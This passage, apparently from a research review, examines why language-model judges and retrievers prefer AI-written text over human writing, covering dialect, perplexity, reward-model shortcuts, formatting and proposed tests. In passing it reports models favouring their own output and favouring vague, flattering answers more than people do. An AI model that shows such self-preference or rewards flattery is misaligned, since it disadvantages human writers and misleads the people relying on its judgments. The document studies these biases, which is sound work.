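There is good evidence that models penalize dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed that dialect triggers covert racial prejudice in language models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared how six models rate pairs of continuations to a text, such as "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". All six rated the standard English version higher, even when the preceding text was in African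 American English. Sentence structure triggered this preference most strongly, so correct spelling alone would not protect a writer from it.

If markers caused the preference for AI-written text, the human-written texts that contain them should account for most of the losses. Suppose a listing with markers always loses to the AI-written one and a listing without them wins half the time. If a fraction *f* of the sellers' listings contain markers, the AI-choice share is 0.5 + 0.5*f*. GPT-4's share of 0.89 would then require markers in 78% of the listings, but GPT-3.5's share of 0.66 would require them in only 32%. Both models' descriptions were compared with the same listings, so markers alone can't explain why GPT-4's share was so much higher.

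The film results are also evidence against markers as the main cause. Many volunteers edit Wikipedia's film summaries into fairly uniform standard English, yet models still chose the film with GPT-4's summary 70% of the time.

Dialect and second-language features could still add to the bias against some writers. Laurito and colleagues warn that the bias may then be strongest against people with the least access to the best models. Researchers could get a first estimate of this added bias without new trials by sorting the 109 human-written listings by these features and comparing how often models chose the listings in each group.

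### Familiarity

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so it can measure how predictable a text is. *Perplexity* summarises this in one number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of words and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave word *i*, given the words before it. Actual models use word fragments called tokens. Suppose a listing describes a lamp's "warm white light", and a model gives the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the last word were "puddle", with a probability of 1/1000, the perplexity would be 20.

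Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models favor text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. They used 33,000 conversations in which two chatbots had answered the same question and a person had chosen the better answer. Eight models then judged the pairs, and GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its own answer, but in only 42.5% when they preferred the other one.

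To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the answers. Four of the six models they could test this way favored lower-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they tested later. For four of the six, it also made little difference whether the pair included the model's own answer. A model's own answers had lower perplexity on average, which could explain why it seemed to favor them.

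This result is a correlation, and predictable answers may also be better in ways that people overlook. Both answers in each pair came from models, so the experiment doesn't compare AI-written with human-written text. It also leaves out the strongest judge, because Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4.

The familiarity explanation also implies that if models find their own text the most predictable, they should favor it over other models' text, but Żatuchin found no detectable own-model premium in the product data. Familiarity could still explain the results if selectors find all AI prose about equally predictable and human prose much less so. But GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's listings more often than its own, so it would have to find GPT-4's text more predictable than its own. Researchers could at least calculate perplexities for the three open-weight selectors, which nobody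 appears to have done for these texts.

Later tests of familiarity in models that judge answers suggest that it explains part of their preferences:

- *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. That corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more inclined to pick an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.
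- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable. Self-preference, measured as a ratio where 1 means none, was still 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* points out that familiarity can't explain the effect of author labels, because the text stays the same when the labels change.

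### Learned shortcuts

A model may also have learned in training that certain features tend to go with the right answer, and may therefore favor any text that has them. The best evidence for this comes from search engines.

A chat model choosing between two listings reads both in one prompt and writes a recommendation. A search model, or retriever, instead scores each passage separately. It converts the query and the passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, calculates a score from the two lists, and ranks the passages by score. Many retrievers learn from relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer a given query.

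In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), Huang, Bi and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that pair human-written passages with AI-written versions of the same content. They scored each retriever's top five results by subtracting the AI-written share from the human-written share, giving more weight to higher ranks, so scores run from −1 (all AI-written) to 1 (all human-written). The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels scored below zero on all 14 collections, though not always significantly. The other eight had mixed preferences.

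Huang and colleagues then took three retrievers that had not learned from relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with labelled passages. The score of one retriever, SimCSE, fell from 0.384 to −0.053 on MS MARCO's own passages. Across the three retrievers and 14 collections, 34 of the 42 scores moved toward AI-written text. The other eight already favored AI-written text and moved closer to zero. Relevance training therefore seems to move retrievers toward a mostly mild preference for AI-written text, whatever they preferred before.

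In MS MARCO, passages labelled relevant had lower perplexity than the rest and used slightly more specific words. AI-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same two ways. A retriever trained on these labels may therefore learn to associate both traits with relevance and tend to favor AI-written text. But perplexity explains only about 0.1% of the variation in the retrievers' scores, so they must rely mostly on other features.

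Further experiments support this account. When Huang and colleagues drew the irrelevant training examples from passages relevant to other queries, the average score was only −0.023, compared with −0.109 when they used hard-to-reject passages from the whole collection. But the change also made the retrievers worse at finding relevant passages, and the two sets of examples differ in difficulty as well as style.

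In the other experiment, they calculated the average difference *n* between the embeddings of AI-written and human-written passages, scaled to length 1, and removed that component from each passage's embedding *v*:

*v*′ = *v* − ⟨*v*, *n*⟩*n*

Here ⟨*v*, *n*⟩ measures how far *v* points in the direction of *n*. In five retrievers, this left 10% to 67% of the original preference, averaged over five collections.

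Search that matches words, without learning from labels, has no fixed preference for human-written or AI-written text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* that it favors human-written documents when people write the queries and AI-written ones when a model rephrases those queries.

Chat models could also pick up shortcuts from another kind of label, people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict these choices, and then train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from one widely used set of such choices. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews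 evidence that longer answers are also overrepresented among the chosen ones.

A reward model can exaggerate these patterns. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. On average, the features had a correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. Further training can partly remove such preferences. When the researchers added training examples in which the altered answer lost, the reward models' rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

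In *StoryAlign* (2026), reward models were much worse at choosing a human-written story over an AI-written one than at choosing the better of two AI-written stories. This suggests that the models favor AI-written text, although the two sets of pairs may also differ in difficulty.

A reward model's preferences may not carry over to a chat model's recommendations, but Bharadwaj and colleagues offer some evidence that they do. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also favored vague and flattering answers more than people did. If training on human choices causes the preference for model-written text, the same model should show less of it before that training. No published study appears to have compared a model before and after that training using matched pairs.

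### Length, formatting and polish

Models may lean toward model-written text because of ordinary features such as formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold text. The table shows the choices of two people and five models on the same 30 pairs. The last column leaves out ties.

| Judge | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Markdown share of clear choices |
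|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |

Soumik describes the gap between Llama and people as moderate, but Llama almost never chose prose when it made a clear choice. GPT-4o's clear choices match people's.

The human figure is weak evidence, because one of the two people was Soumik and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. In a larger human test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, with 300 participants for each of four features, reward models' choices about lists differed from the majority's in only about 15% of pairs. People may share much of the models' preference for formatting, in which case it would add little to the gap between human and model choices.

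Formatting can affect a model's choice only if the texts differ in it, and the PNAS article doesn't give a count of lists or headings in the AI-written listings. Markdown affected the choices of Soumik's judges much less in creative writing than in mathematics or factual answers, so the result may not apply to sales copy.

Models differ in their preferences about length. Soumik compared short answers with versions that were on average 2.8 times as long but mostly added filler. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the longer version, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. Length can't fully explain why models favor model-written text, because they also favored GPT-4's abstracts, which were roughly as long as the human ones.

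Polish is harder to define, and some of what seems like polish may not make a text better. When the reward models chose between vague and specific answers to scientific questions, their choices differed from people's more than half the time. Models might also favor a listing full of broad, pleasant claims.

### Summaries of news and how-to articles

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preference for AI-written text depends on how much that text differs from the human version. They used 286 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and 276 how-to guides from WikiSum, each with a human-written summary of 95 to 105 words. Five small models wrote competing summaries of about 100 words, which largely rules out length as an explanation.

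Nine models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters then chose which summary was better, with the original article in the prompt. Each model saw every pair in both orders. Fang and colleagues counted a choice only if the model picked the same summary both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. The study includes 6,744 AI-written summaries and over 94,000 judgments.

The researchers measured the overlap between the human and AI-written summaries by averaging four standard scores that count shared words and short phrases. The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap, and they chose the AI-written one more often as overlap decreased. This held for every judge except the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, whether the judge tended to favor the first or the last summary.

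Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because judges have less to choose between when two summaries overlap more, so they declare more ties. But when overlap was lower, the additional clear wins went mainly to the AI-written summaries. Judges with no preference for either kind should have given more clear wins to both.

The judges also favored summaries by Gemma 3 1B, a very small model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B preferred its summaries to a similar degree, although they had opposite position biases. It seems unlikely that a model this small writes better summaries than people do, which suggests that the judges were responding to a style that models of different sizes share. However, Fang and colleagues had no human judges, so they can't rule out that readers would agree with the models. The human-written CNN and Daily Mail summaries were also originally bullet-point highlights, which may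 read less smoothly than a paragraph written as a whole.

The judges used by Fang and colleagues favored model-written summaries even though they could see the source article. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, much stronger models from 2026 also saw the source and usually preferred the human summary. Their greater ability may explain the difference, but they also had explicit criteria, such as faithfulness to the source, while Fang and colleagues only asked for the best summary.

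### Tests that could separate the causes

Each proposed cause can be tested with a different change to the product experiment. If a cause matters, the models' preference for AI-written descriptions should shrink under the conditions listed for it in the table.

| Proposed cause | Change to the experiment |
|---|---|
| Halo effect | Give the selector test results or other direct evidence about the product |
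| Missing social markers | Remove dialect and second-language features from the human text and leave the rest alone |
| Familiarity | Reword the AI-written text so that it is less predictable but equally clear |
| Learned shortcuts | Use the same model before its training on human choices |
| Surface features | Give both texts the same length and formatting |

Laurito and colleagues suggest starting with a stylometric analysis, which measures features such as vocabulary and sentence length. Researchers could then check which features predict the selectors' choices. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) found in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* that a few features, mainly lexical diversity and entropy (a statistical measure of variety), separate AI-written from human-written text across eight models and five domains. Huang and colleagues similarly compared perplexity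 and word specificity in pairs of search passages. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis of the products, abstracts and films in the original experiments.

Rewriting the descriptions would provide stronger evidence, because it would change the style but keep the facts. A model could rewrite the seller's listing in its own style, and a person could rewrite the AI-written listing. If style causes the preference, models should choose the version in a model's style, whoever wrote the original. According to Żatuchin, *Beyond the Surface* found that putting both answers into one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, but that experiment tested judges' preference for their own answers.

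Fang and colleagues came closer to this test by having models rephrase human summaries in their own style while keeping as many long phrases as possible. The preference for the AI version then largely disappeared. Mistral, for example, chose it less than 25% of the time when the overlap score was above 0.5. A light rewrite apparently isn't enough to produce the preference. This fits Shan and colleagues' finding that AI-edited text differs from AI-written text, with only a small rise in lexical diversity and a fall in entropy.

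A full rewrite by a model can change predictability, dialect, formatting and tone all at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a method that could isolate some of these features. A model first rewrote an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Both of the versions compared had therefore been rewritten by a model, so general traces of AI rewriting should largely cancel out. The same method could test length or jargon in product listings, but testing AI style itself would require human editors to make the changes.

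*Activation steering* changes the model making the choice rather than the text. While the model runs, researchers add numbers to its activations, the intermediate values it calculates, to strengthen or weaken a tendency. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) applied this to models' preference for their own output when judging news summaries, and measured how often steering changed sound decisions as well as biased ones. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, steering shifted the preference for standard English more than prompting or a common form of fine-tuning did.

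A direct test of the social-marker explanation would be to steer a model away from its dialect preference while it chooses between matched product listings. If it still chose the AI-written listings just as often, dialect could hardly be the main cause. Laurito and colleagues propose steering as future work, but no published study appears to have tried it on their pairs. The closest result on matched texts comes from changing search embeddings, which reduced the preference for AI-written passages but did not identify which features of the text caused it.
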